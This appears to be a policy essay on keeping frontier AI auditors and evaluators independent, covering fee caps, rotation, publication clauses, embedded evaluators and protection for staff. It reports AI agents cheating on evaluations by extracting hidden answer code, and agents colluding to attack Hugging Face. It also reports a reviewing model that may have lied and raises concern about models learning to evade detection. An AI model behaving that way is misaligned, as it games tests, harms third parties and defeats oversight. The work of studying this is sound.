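Many AI developers will probably keep choosing and paying their own auditors for some years, because a pooled fund or random assignment requires either a law or an agreement among competitors. Financial auditors have been chosen and paid by their clients for decades, under rules that restrict how much they earn from each client, how long they serve it, which jobs their staff can take, and which shares their staff can own. The effectiveness of such rules depends partly on whether lenient auditors know they are being lenient.

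### How an honest auditor becomes lenient

Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that an auditor who wants to keep a client interprets ambiguous evidence in the client's favour and sincerely believes her conclusion, and that few auditors decide to sell a false opinion. They call this moral seduction because it happens gradually. If an auditor accepted a doubtful figure last year, she will find it hard to reject a slightly worse one this year, since that would mean admitting that her last report was wrong.

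In an experiment that Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described in 2002, professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outsider doing business with it. The participants had no actual client, so a real fee might have a stronger effect. But they also had no colleagues checking their work and no risk of a lawsuit, and those checks might make auditors more careful in real audits.

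AI testing leaves a lot of room for this kind of bias. An evaluator has to decide how long to keep trying to make a model perform a dangerous task, and whether a near miss counts. If she looks for bugs only when a result is alarming, her report will be too favourable even though every test in it is real.

Some leniency is deliberate. At least some of the auditors in Gujarat who reported so many readings just under the legal limit probably knew those readings were false. Penalties can deter deliberate false reporting, but they do little about a bias the auditor has not noticed. Removing the auditor's interest in the result helps prevent both.

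### What an auditor may sell

The simplest rule is a ban on fees that depend on the result. The European Union's Regulation 537/2014 imposes one on auditors of listed companies, banks and other "public-interest entities". The FRC, the UK's audit regulator, also treats a later bonus as a banned fee if it rewards an outcome rather than extra work. The ban should not cover pay for accuracy like Gujarat's, which did not depend on whether the plant passed. The EU rule could allow such pay because it exempts fees that a court or public authority sets.

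The ban on selling other services to an audit client was in large part a response to the 2001 collapse of Enron, an American energy company. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for the company. Koivula and Tlaie recount that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), bars an audit firm from keeping the books of a company it audits, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets, running its internal audits, or acting as its manager, broker or lawyer. The firm can sell the company other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. The committee's members sit on the company's board and may not take consulting fees from the company.

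The EU bans auditors from selling their audit clients a longer list of services, including much tax work. If an auditor sells a client permitted services for three years in a row, its fees for them cannot exceed 70% of the average annual audit fee over those years. An auditor that averages €1 million a year for the audit can therefore earn at most €700,000 from the permitted services.

Restrictions on selling consulting to audit clients address two problems. Consulting income gives the auditor more to lose by displeasing the client, and an auditor that designs a client's controls will later have to judge its own work. A firm might also underprice the audit to win consulting business. IESBA's *Revised Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2022), guidance from the body that writes the international ethics code for accountants, explains that a firm generally may not charge less for an audit because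 it sells the client other services.

Evidence is mixed on whether auditors become more lenient when they sell other services to the companies they audit. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more of these services from their auditor showed more signs of managing their reported earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between the fees for such services and auditors' willingness to warn that a company might fail. The case for banning these services rests more on the risk that auditors will review their own firm's work, which does not depend on the size of the fees.

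The EU's cap seems to have had a modest effect on what companies buy. According to the European Commission's *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022), which consultants wrote, 234 companies in its sample were above the 70% level in 2015. More than half had fallen below it by 2018, but another 84 had risen above it, so the total may have dropped only to about 200. Audit committee members, who are well placed to know but also chose the auditors, said that limits on other services had made auditors more independent.

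### Rotating partners and firms

An auditor may defend her own past judgements, so rotation replaces her with someone who hasn't judged the company's accounts before. In the United States, a firm must replace the partner who leads an audit, and the one who reviews it, after five years. The EU allows seven years, followed by at least three away from the client. The UK allows five years and then requires five away, though the audit committee can extend the initial five years to seven if a change would harm the audit. If the client moves to a new audit firm and the partner moves too, her years on the audit at the old firm still count toward the limit.

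The EU also makes companies change audit firms after ten years. Member states can extend the limit to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it hires a second auditor to work alongside the first. The old firm then cannot audit the company for four years.

Congress considered compulsory rotation of audit firms in 2002 but asked for a study instead. Lennox's *Auditor tenure and rotation* quotes GAO's 2003 conclusion that compulsory rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to improve independence and quality. GAO pointed to the cost of changing firms and the loss of the old auditor's knowledge.

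Europe's experience has not settled whether auditor rotation works. The European Commission's study found that more than half of the auditors in its sample had changed between 2016 and 2020. Audit committee members, and to a lesser extent auditors, thought rotation had improved independence and quality. But the study found that the reform had not increased competition as intended, because the four largest firms kept most of the market. Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac, as summarised by Audit Analytics, found more rivalry among the largest firms and a bigger market share for smaller ones, along with higher audit costs. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank, argues that the EU's rules have failed to achieve their goals, and notes that few of the original proposals survived intense lobbying.

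None of this shows that changing firms makes audits more accurate. Changing only the lead partner costs less than changing firms, because the firm keeps its knowledge of the client, but the new partner still works for a firm that wants to keep the contract.

The ten-year limit also does little to reduce the auditor's wish to keep the client until the last few years, because the client can decline to renew much earlier. The audit firm from the previous section makes $200,000 a year on a client, and an unfavourable report cuts its chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. Reporting honestly therefore costs it up to $720,000 in expected profit when nine more years are available, and $80,000 when one is left. A single three-year contract that the client can neither cancel nor renew would remove this cost from the start, as long as the auditor does not hope to sell the client something else afterwards.

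Fixed terms do not require many auditors. If each term lasts T years and an auditor must then stay away for G years, a developer needs at least

(T + G) / T

qualified auditors, rounded up. Three-year terms with three-year gaps need two auditors, and two-year terms with four-year gaps need three. If only one organisation is qualified, it will have to stay and change the people who lead the work.

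### Later jobs and unsold shares

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. The firm loses the client if one of its auditors takes such a job too soon, so it has a reason to discourage the move. The rule covers only a few posts, and a version for AI companies should also cover the heads of safety, security and research, because auditors of those companies are more likely to want those jobs.

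There is little direct evidence on how long a cooling-off period should be. A year or two may be enough to stop an auditor from negotiating a job while she writes her report, but it won't stop her from hoping for one later. She should also have to disclose any job offer she receives during the audit and pause her work on the audit until someone has reviewed what she has done.

People also move from developers to auditors, and they often bring shares with them. An auditor who holds $1 million of shares in the developer she is auditing would lose $50,000 if a harsh report lowered the share price by 5%. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly even if they want to.

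Under UK rules, someone who joins an audit firm must sell any prohibited shares on or before arrival, unless there is no market for them or she has no power to sell. In that case she can keep them until a sale is possible, provided the firm's ethics partner approves the delay. While she holds shares in the company, she cannot work on its audit, sell it other services or work in the same part of the firm as the partner who leads the audit.

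Brundage and colleagues propose a looser rule for frontier AI because so many of the experts hold such shares. A lead auditor could not hold shares directly in the audited company and would have to disclose indirect holdings, such as a stake in a fund that owns its shares. Everyone else on the audit could keep direct shares if they disclosed them. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee of the developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task but could not lead the audit.

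A hypothetical example shows why conflict-of-interest rules can be stricter for audit leaders than for other team members. Suppose 30 people are qualified to lead an audit of one developer. Nine hold its shares and six worked there in the past year, with four in both groups, and another five have just finished a term as its auditor. Excluding all of them leaves 14 candidates, which is plenty for choosing one leader. If the same rules apply to everyone on a team of 15, the audit cannot go ahead.

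The compromise is weak because a subcontractor may make the most important judgement. If a former employee who owns shares in the company runs the only test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon, a lead auditor who is not a biologist will have trouble challenging her. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work, but point out that this could happen even without conflict-of-interest rules.

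It would be safer to apply the strict rule on shareholding to anyone who decides what a result means, whatever their title. A shareholder could still explain the developer's systems or write test code, but someone without shares should write the conclusion and decide when to stop testing. The rule should also cover shares in competitors, because an auditor with a stake in one developer may gain from a harsh report on another.

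### Named signatures and disclosure

Some countries require the partner who led an audit to sign the report in her own name, not just the firm's. Signing puts her reputation at risk, which may make her more careful and gives her a reason to refuse to put her name to an audit that someone else controls.

The best-known evidence comes from *Costs and benefits of requiring an engagement partner signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013), which compared company accounts before and after the UK required the partner leading an audit to sign the report by name. It found fewer unusual accounting adjustments in the first year, and fewer companies that only just met an earnings target. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which state reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose significantly, perhaps because auditors did more work or wanted more pay for the personal risk.

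The UK's partner signature rule took effect during the financial crisis, which could itself have made auditors more cautious. Carcello and Li partly addressed this by comparing UK companies with similar ones in the United States and other European countries, and their results generally held. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information*, found that UK analysts also had better information after the change, partly because audits had improved.

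*Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner* (Blay et al., 2014) used several measures of audit quality and found no substantial change in the Netherlands after a similar rule took effect. The British and Dutch results may differ because the countries' markets differ, or because the crisis explains some of the British gains. A signature is still worth requiring for AI audits because it adds little burden, but a designer should not expect it to improve audits much on its own.

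Disclosure also costs little. The international code for accountants requires a firm that audits a public-interest entity to publish its fees if the client does not, unless the law forbids it. The firm must refuse any client that insists on keeping them secret. AI auditors could likewise refuse secrecy clauses, and publish their staff's shareholdings and former employers.

Readers may not know how to adjust for a disclosed conflict of interest, and disclosure can even make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, and they inflated their advice. They inflated it further when they had to reveal how they were paid, perhaps because they felt the volunteers had been warned. The volunteers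 discounted the advice, but not by enough.

Professional readers might use disclosures better than volunteers who meet an adviser once, because an insurer that reads many audit reports can learn which auditors miss problems. But an insurer told that an auditor gets 40% of its income from one developer still can't work out how much that worsens the findings. Disclosure is most useful when someone can act on it, for example by ordering a second audit.

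### Working out a fee cap for frontier AI

An auditor that gets most of its income from one client may not survive losing that client. Sarbanes-Oxley sets no fixed limit on this dependence, but other rulebooks do.

| Rules | Share of the audit firm's income from one client | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| EU, public-interest entities | Over 15% in each of three years | The firm discusses it with the audit committee, which can let it stay for up to two more years if the share remains that high |
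| International code, public-interest entities | Over 15% | The firm tells the client's board or equivalent in the first year, has an outsider review its work from the second, and leaves after five unless a regulator or professional body agrees that staying is in the public interest |
| UK, listed companies and public-interest entities | Regularly over 10% | The firm resigns or does not seek reappointment |
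| UK, other companies | Regularly over 15% | The same, with an outside review from 10% |

These thresholds are conventions. Nobody has shown that auditors become lenient at 15% and not at 12% or 25%.

If all an auditor's clients pay the same, it needs at least seven to stay under a 15% cap and ten to meet a 10% one. An auditor that serves only five developers gets an average of 20% from each. To meet a cap of c, it needs other income of at least

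X = L / c − D

where L is what its largest client pays and D is what all the developers pay together. The table again assumes $1 million for a typical audit.

| Developers' payments | Largest client's share | Other income for a 15% cap | Other income for a 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pays $1m | 100% | $5.7m | $9m |
| Five pay $1m each | 20% | $1.7m | $5m |
| Four pay $1m and one pays $3m | 43% | $13m | $23m |
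| Seven pay $1m each | 14% | None | $3m |

An auditor with five equal clients could feasibly meet a 15% cap on the share of its income from any one client, but a 10% cap would require it to earn as much from other sources as from all five developers combined. One large client makes either cap much harder to meet. The most thorough audits cost the most, so a strict cap could discourage an auditor from doing more work for the developer that most needs it.

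The other income can create conflicts of its own:

- A $5 million grant would bring the auditor with five equal clients under the 10% cap, but half its income would then come from one donor. That matters less if the donor has no stake in the results, so the auditor should check whether it holds shares in a developer.
- Government contracts add a payer that may also be one of the developer's customers, and that may want a favourable verdict on a model it already uses.
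- Audits of smaller AI companies, or of hospitals and banks that use AI, are probably the best source. These clients may still buy their models from a developer under audit, but most of them would want to know about a fault.
- Work for a developer's investors is riskier than it looks. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so consulting for one of these investors could give the auditor a second reason to please the developer. The UK adds together fees from companies under common control, but a minority stake would not usually count.

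Large consulting firms can easily meet any of these caps. A firm with $10 billion in revenue would get 0.01% of it from a $1 million audit, even if the partner in charge worked for nobody else. The UK addresses part of this problem by applying the cap to the part of the firm that determines the lead partner's profit share, but only where partners do not share profits across the whole firm. A rule for AI audits should always measure dependence at that level.

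The cap on fees should also count payment in kind, as the international code does. Free computing credits have a market price, which an evaluator can add to the fees the developer pays. Early access to an unreleased model has no market price, so a cap cannot account for an evaluator's fear of losing it.

A strict cap applied only to audit income would also shrink the market. If ten developers each hire one auditor and every auditor needs seven clients, there is room for only one auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a large and varied pool of auditors, and suggest that the threshold for frontier AI may need to be higher than 10% or 15%.

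Losing a client can also push an auditor over a cap. If one of ten equal clients leaves, each of the other nine accounts for 11% of the auditor's income, and dropping another to comply would raise the share to 12.5%. The FRC's *Key changes to the revised Ethical Standard* (2024) records that smaller British firms feared such a "downward spiral" from a rule that adds together related companies' fees. The regulator kept the rule but promised to keep talking to the firms.

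For frontier AI, it would be workable to let an auditor get at most 25% of its revenue from any one client, with an outside review of the audit whenever a client provides more than 15%. An auditor with five equal clients could then lose one and still comply. Averaging revenue over three years would prevent one large project from forcing an auditor to resign, and new auditors could have three years to find other clients. The 25% figure is a judgement about how strict a cap the market can support, and the cap should fall as more companies buy audits.

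### Which rules a small market can bear

The rules that cost few experts can apply in full. Those that exclude people or firms need adjusting.

| Rule | Version for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| No fee tied to the result | Keep in full, and ban bonuses and promises of future work that depend on the verdict |
| Ban on other services | Keep in full. The auditor cannot write the developer's safety policy, build its safeguards or promote its products |
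| Lead auditor's signature | Keep in full, and have specialists sign for the parts they judged |
| Disclosure | Keep in full, including credits, shares and former employers |
| Rotation of people | Keep, with a new lead auditor at least every five years |
| Rotation of firms | Use fixed terms of about three years where at least two firms are qualified |
| Cooling-off periods | One year for leaders and senior specialists, and narrow tasks for other recent employees |
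| Shareholdings | No stake in any frontier developer for anyone who interprets results, and disclosure for the rest |
| Income cap | 25%, with an outside review above 15% |

The service ban would rule out arrangements like Accenture's, in which a firm evaluates Anthropic's models while helping to sell them. It would also require some care with ordinary testing, because an auditor that designs the repair for a failed safeguard will be judging its own work at the next audit. The auditor can still tell the developer which safeguard failed and how.

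Any exception should be public, name the person or firm it covers, and expire after a fixed period. Without an expiry date, a developer could keep citing the shortage of experts after it had eased. Lawmakers have started to write some of these rules into AI audit laws, including California's, but even a complete set would still let a developer choose an auditor whose honest opinions it already likes.

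## Securing access, choice of method and the right to publish

An evaluator can refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer for access. METR lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with a company. It tested DeepSeek-R1 without any company's help, which an outsider can do once a model is public. But an outsider needs the developer's agreement to study unreleased models and internal incident records, or to interview the staff who know what happened.

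Dependence on a company for access can be harder to escape than dependence on money, because an evaluator can replace one foundation's grant with another's, but only OpenAI can give it access to OpenAI's records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident at OpenAI. METR wrote that wanting to stay on good terms with companies, and not to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI had paid no fee, and METR reported no threats.

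The contract has to provide most of the protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract cover access rights, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. It also warns that nobody can foresee every kind of access an evaluator will need, so the contract should set out how the evaluator can request more.

### The evaluators' minimum conditions

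The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published its voluntary standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. SecureBio, which helped to write it, describes how it meets each condition:

| AEF-1 condition | SecureBio's practice |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Tests a version as close as possible to the one customers will get, asks for another without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it had |
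| Few conflicts of interest | Discloses funding and other ties, and takes no money that depends on the result |
| Analytic autonomy | Chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the write-up |
| Transparent methods and results | Reports the tests, settings, scores and length of access |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, says whether this affects the conclusions, and does not let developers hide bad results |

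Adan and colleagues explain that AEF-1 requires evaluators to be able at least to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to see its internal workings. Evaluators also need enough time and computing power to follow up on unexpected findings. Adan and colleagues point out that the organisations behind such standards mostly had these resources already.

AEF-1 puts no duty on developers. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited, it says so in its report, which helps readers but does not get SecureBio more access. Its practice of not allowing developers to conceal unfavourable findings can also conflict with its contracts, because as a lowest-tier evaluator at Anthropic it needs the company's approval to publish.

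Industry guidance starts from the developer's needs. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its member companies use outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their claims, add independent methods and bring in expertise. Internal teams typically carry out both main stages of the risk assessment, which cover the model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outside assessors complement that work. Under AEF-1, by contrast, the evaluator controls the analysis.

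Sometimes it is more practical for outside evaluators to review a developer's tests than to run their own. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it retrained them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked them to review it instead. It changed its method in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. Such a review can find errors in the developer's tests, but it is less likely to find a danger that the developer did not test for.

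Governments have concentrated on measurement. The guidance in NAAIMES (2026) comes from a ten-member network, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, that wants to build internationally recognised ways of evaluating advanced AI. A Canadian government paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for others to judge an evaluation's limits and repeat it where feasible. Both aims are useful, but a developer with the power to block publication can still keep a well-measured result from the public.

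Even governments can take part in an evaluation without controlling it. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and checked test data in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model itself or had the right to repeat the tests.

### Who chooses the tests

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on one choice of method. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a huge margin of error, when it left those attempts out.

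METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A developer that controlled the write-up could have published only the 11-hour figure to make the model look safe, or only the 270-hour figure to impress customers, without falsifying anything. The contract should therefore let the evaluator choose its tests, decide how to score them and report results under other reasonable methods. The developer can still point out mistakes.

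### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate on its premises.

The evaluators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. OpenAI had reasonably asked for one of them, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. But the agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. Those answers would have been at least as useful to readers who wanted to know if the misbehaviour could happen again.

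The researchers first planned to spend two days on site and initially had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then revised its report substantially. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the extra data, but the team had no right to it. If OpenAI had refused, METR would have had to publish a much less complete account or nothing.

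Access also included computing power. At METR's request, OpenAI raised the amount of text the team could process each minute from 40 million tokens (fragments of words) to 400 million.

The team also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyse most of the data. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. An evaluator should have the right to check such work with another company's model. The developer may object to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but it could let the evaluator run a downloadable model on the developer's own machines.

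Readers need these details to judge the findings. Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed a standard format for them in 2025, the "audit card", with six headings. A card for this investigation might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Two people from METR and one from Redwood; no fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
| Scope | Seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July |
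| Method | Analysis of messages and transcripts, mostly by AI agents, with human spot checks |
| Access | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts and conversations with nine researchers; no use of the main model involved and no direct access to OpenAI's data systems |
| Integrity | OpenAI selected the data; METR traced a random sample of 100 messages to test whether the transcripts were complete |
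| Review | OpenAI could redact any non-public information; METR says that, apart from cases it noted, this removed nothing else important to its conclusions |

A card like this takes almost no effort to produce, and it lets readers compare evaluations. It cannot give the evaluator better access, but a developer might hesitate to refuse a request if the refusal will appear in a standard table next to its competitors' answers.

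### Redaction and delay

OpenAI's published contract excerpts set no deadline for the written approval that assessors need before publication, so OpenAI could block a report by never replying. The excerpts also define confidential information broadly enough to include the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract, so an assessor would need permission to tell readers what restrictions it had accepted. METR avoided this problem in the Hugging Face investigation by agreeing at the start that it could describe the general scope and terms.

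Some of the restrictions end when a model becomes public. OpenAI told a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risks, that evaluators can publish freely about tests they run themselves on a released model. Results from before the release need approval, and OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. Restrictions that end only at release don't end for models that a company uses internally and never releases. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was internal. One excerpt does end confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

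A redaction can leave the conclusions intact and still remove something readers would want to know. In its review of the gpt-oss tests, METR (2025) recommended clearer criteria for OpenAI's risk thresholds. It wanted to compare the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so METR removed the comparison at its request. Showing a change to safety criteria is unlikely to have revealed many trade secrets, but a company may have good reason to protect drafts in general, since staff write more candidly when they know they won't be quoted.

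METR sent companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* a week before publication, making clear that it was not asking for approval. It made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. But it also offered companies a "silent exit", which let them drop out without readers learning of it, and said that its need for good relationships had influenced that decision. Companies with the worst results have the most reason to drop out, and if they do, the remaining results will make the industry look safer than it is.

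Long delays can make a report useless. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and its evaluation of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 104 days later. If OpenAI had delayed the first report by 90 days, readers would have had it for only two weeks before the next one appeared.

### Working inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work inside the company with its laptops, office space and access to internal systems. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that their access is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic also agreed to let METR publish without its approval, which was a recent concession. Earlier that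 week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Evaluators working inside a company could answer questions that they can't answer by testing a finished model. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving. But it worried that a later model that misbehaved less might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thought nobody could rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

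Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the evaluators' access but not their authority, because a bank cannot choose or remove its inspectors, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Without a law that gives evaluators a right of access, a contract that Anthropic could not cancel early would bring the arrangement closer to bank supervision.

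Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may also come to adopt those people's views. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators to reduce this risk. METR could replace one or two of the six evaluators at a time, so that the team keeps its knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

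The three disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he was told he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

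OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and remained committed to outside evaluators, according to NPR's reporting in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). None of the three answered NPR's requests for an interview.

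The public statements do not show who is right. OpenAI may have been responding to a serious breach, and may be unable to describe the information without disclosing it. But the researchers warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will find it safest to say very little.

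Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. Encouragement is welcome, but it would not protect someone whose manager later decided that she had said too much. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A contract should add three protections:

- The developer lists in writing what staff may not tell the evaluator, and they may share anything else.
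- An honest mistake about that list is not grounds for dismissal if the information went only to an evaluator bound by confidentiality.
- If the developer dismisses someone within a year of her contact with the evaluator, it gives her written reasons and an outside arbitrator can review them.

The third rule would let someone other than the employer examine the evidence for a dismissal, including evidence the employer cannot publish. It would not prevent a justified dismissal.

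### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. A competitor could learn from details of how a model works, and theft of the model itself could not be undone. Each additional laptop and login gives an attacker another way in. RUSI (2026), a report from a British defence think tank with support from Google, classifies these risks and matches them to different types of access. Some findings are also dangerous to publish, such as a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. METR also thinks developers can reasonably check reports for accidental disclosures.

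The hardest disputes concern information that is both commercially valuable and relevant to safety. A model's written reasoning is one example, since it may reveal both how the company trained the model and what the model was trying to do. METR's private report to OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, and METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers could still follow the argument, but they had to trust METR's paraphrases.

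Secure rooms deal with much of the risk of theft, because evaluators work on the developer's machines under supervision and cannot take copies away. Evaluators can also protect information themselves. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. The strictest limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames.

If an evaluator works in a room that the developer controls, the developer can log every query, learn the test questions and train its next model to answer them. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private for this reason. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to protect both sides. A simpler measure is to have an outside security officer keep the logs and open them only after a suspected leak.

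An independent referee with access to the full report should also review disputed redactions and decide whether each passage is confidential and whether removing it would mislead readers. The developer should not be able to choose the referee on its own, and the referee should explain each decision as far as confidentiality allows.

When a developer refuses access altogether, the evaluator can draw an adverse inference. Courts sometimes do this when a party withholds evidence, by assuming that the evidence would have hurt its case. How much a refusal reveals depends on how often companies with nothing to hide also refuse. The chance that there is a problem, given a refusal, is

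p × r₁ / (p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₀)

Here p is the chance of a problem before the refusal, r₁ is how often companies with a problem refuse, and r₀ is how often companies without one do. Suppose p is 30% and r₁ is 80%. If 40% of companies without a problem refuse because they fear leaks, a refusal raises the chance of a problem only to 46%. If a secure room removes most of that fear and only 5% of these companies refuse, a refusal raises the chance to 87%.

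These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why secure rooms and adverse inference work best together. An evaluator could abuse adverse inference by demanding irrelevant secrets and counting each refusal against the developer. The referee should therefore check that the request was relevant and that the developer had a safe way to grant it. If both are true, the evaluator can report the developer's claim as unproven. If the claim concerns a dangerous ability, the evaluator can assume the model has that ability until the developer allows a test.

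### A weak clause and a strong one

A weak publication clause might look quite reasonable:

> The evaluator may publish its findings with the developer's written approval. The developer will review each draft for accuracy and confidentiality, and will not withhold approval unreasonably.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons fail in three attempts out of ten. Under this clause, the developer could spend months disputing whether the attempts were realistic, because its right to review accuracy has no deadline. It could remove the failure rate as confidential and publish its own summary saying that outside experts had tested the safeguards. The evaluator could argue that this was unreasonable, but it would probably have to sue a company whose next model it wants to test.

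A strong clause is longer:

The contract lasts three years, and the developer may not end it, reduce access or punish an employee because of a finding. The evaluator may follow a finding beyond the agreed questions, and it lists any relevant access that the developer refused. It sends the developer a draft 14 days before publication but does not need approval to publish. The developer may remove only customer data, legally privileged material, details that would help someone copy the model, and instructions that would help someone cause serious harm. It may not remove a conclusion, a failure rate or a description of the evaluator's access. The evaluator marks every removal and may say whether it agrees. A referee whom both sides chose at the start settles disputes within seven days. If the referee misses that deadline, the evaluator publishes without the disputed passage and says so.

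Under the strong clause, the three failures in ten would be public within 21 days. The developer could still remove the prompts that defeated its safeguards, correct errors and publish a reply. It could also reduce access and cite some other reason, such as security, so the referee should have the power to restore access while investigating.

The developer could also release the model before the report came out, because the right to publish does not allow the evaluator to stop a launch. An evaluation that needs 20 working days takes four weeks, and notice and a dispute can add another three. The evaluator therefore needs access at least seven weeks before launch for the public to have the report by launch day.

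## Checking the auditors' own work

An auditor with nothing to fear from the company it audits can still do a poor job. Suppose a fund picks an auditor at random and pays it a flat $1 million to examine an AI developer. If the auditor skips $300,000 worth of tests, it keeps that $300,000, and the developer has no reason to complain. Another auditor might run every test but misread the results. Someone therefore has to check auditors' work as well as protect their independence.

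| Check | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An outside body tests an auditor's skills and procedures before it starts work | An auditor that can do good work may still not do it |
| Second-team review | Colleagues who took no part in the audit go over it before publication | They work for the same firm |
| File inspection | An overseer reads the auditor's records to see whether the evidence supports its opinion | A tidy file can support a wrong conclusion |
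| Back-check | Someone else repeats the measurement | It costs money and needs a result that others can reproduce |
| Liability | People whom a bad audit harmed can sue the auditor | It comes after the harm, and a small auditor cannot pay much |
| Loss of licence | A regulator bans the auditor from the market | A regulator may hesitate to use it where auditors are scarce |

None of these checks works unless the regulator applies it in practice. Before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator there had to recertify every audit team every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But Duflo and colleagues write that officials thought the reports were too unreliable to use, so they reviewed them mostly as a formality. This left auditors with little reason to make the reports reliable.

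### When honesty pays

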